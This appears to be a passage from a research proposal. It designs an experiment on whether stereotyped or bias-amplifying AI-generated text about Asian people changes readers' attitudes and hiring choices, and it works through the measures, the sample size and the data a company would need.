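| Reproduced | Stereotyped as often as in comparable training text | AI |
| Amplified | Twice the odds of a stereotyped trait | AI |
| Reproduced, human label | Same text as the reproduced version | Human writers |

If the reproduced version worsened attitudes compared with the neutral one, models could do harm without amplifying bias. The difference between the reproduced and amplified versions would show how much amplification adds to that effect. The last version would test whether people take a stereotype more seriously when they think it comes from an AI, as Glickman and Sharot's results suggest.

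Participants would answer questions about Asian people before the month, right after it and a few months later. The questions should measure warmth, competence, leadership, belonging and resentment separately, because an overall rating could improve while people became less willing to accept an Asian manager. Participants would also choose between equally qualified applicants for an engineering job and a management job, to test decisions as well as attitudes. Researchers should analyse Asian participants separately, since the risk for them is coming to believe the stereotype about themselves. At the end, researchers should explain the study's purpose to everyone.

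The study would need about 1,570 people per version, or roughly 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions. Detecting half that difference would take about 25,000 people in total. A sample of that size is expensive for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

A company would also have to supply the missing data on how much stereotyped text users see. Its researchers could take a random sample of anonymised conversations and measure how many describe an Asian person, how many of those descriptions are stereotyped, and how unevenly the stereotyped ones are spread among users. The experiment could then show people a realistic amount of stereotyped text. Otherwise, it might find a real effect, but only from an amount that hardly anyone sees.
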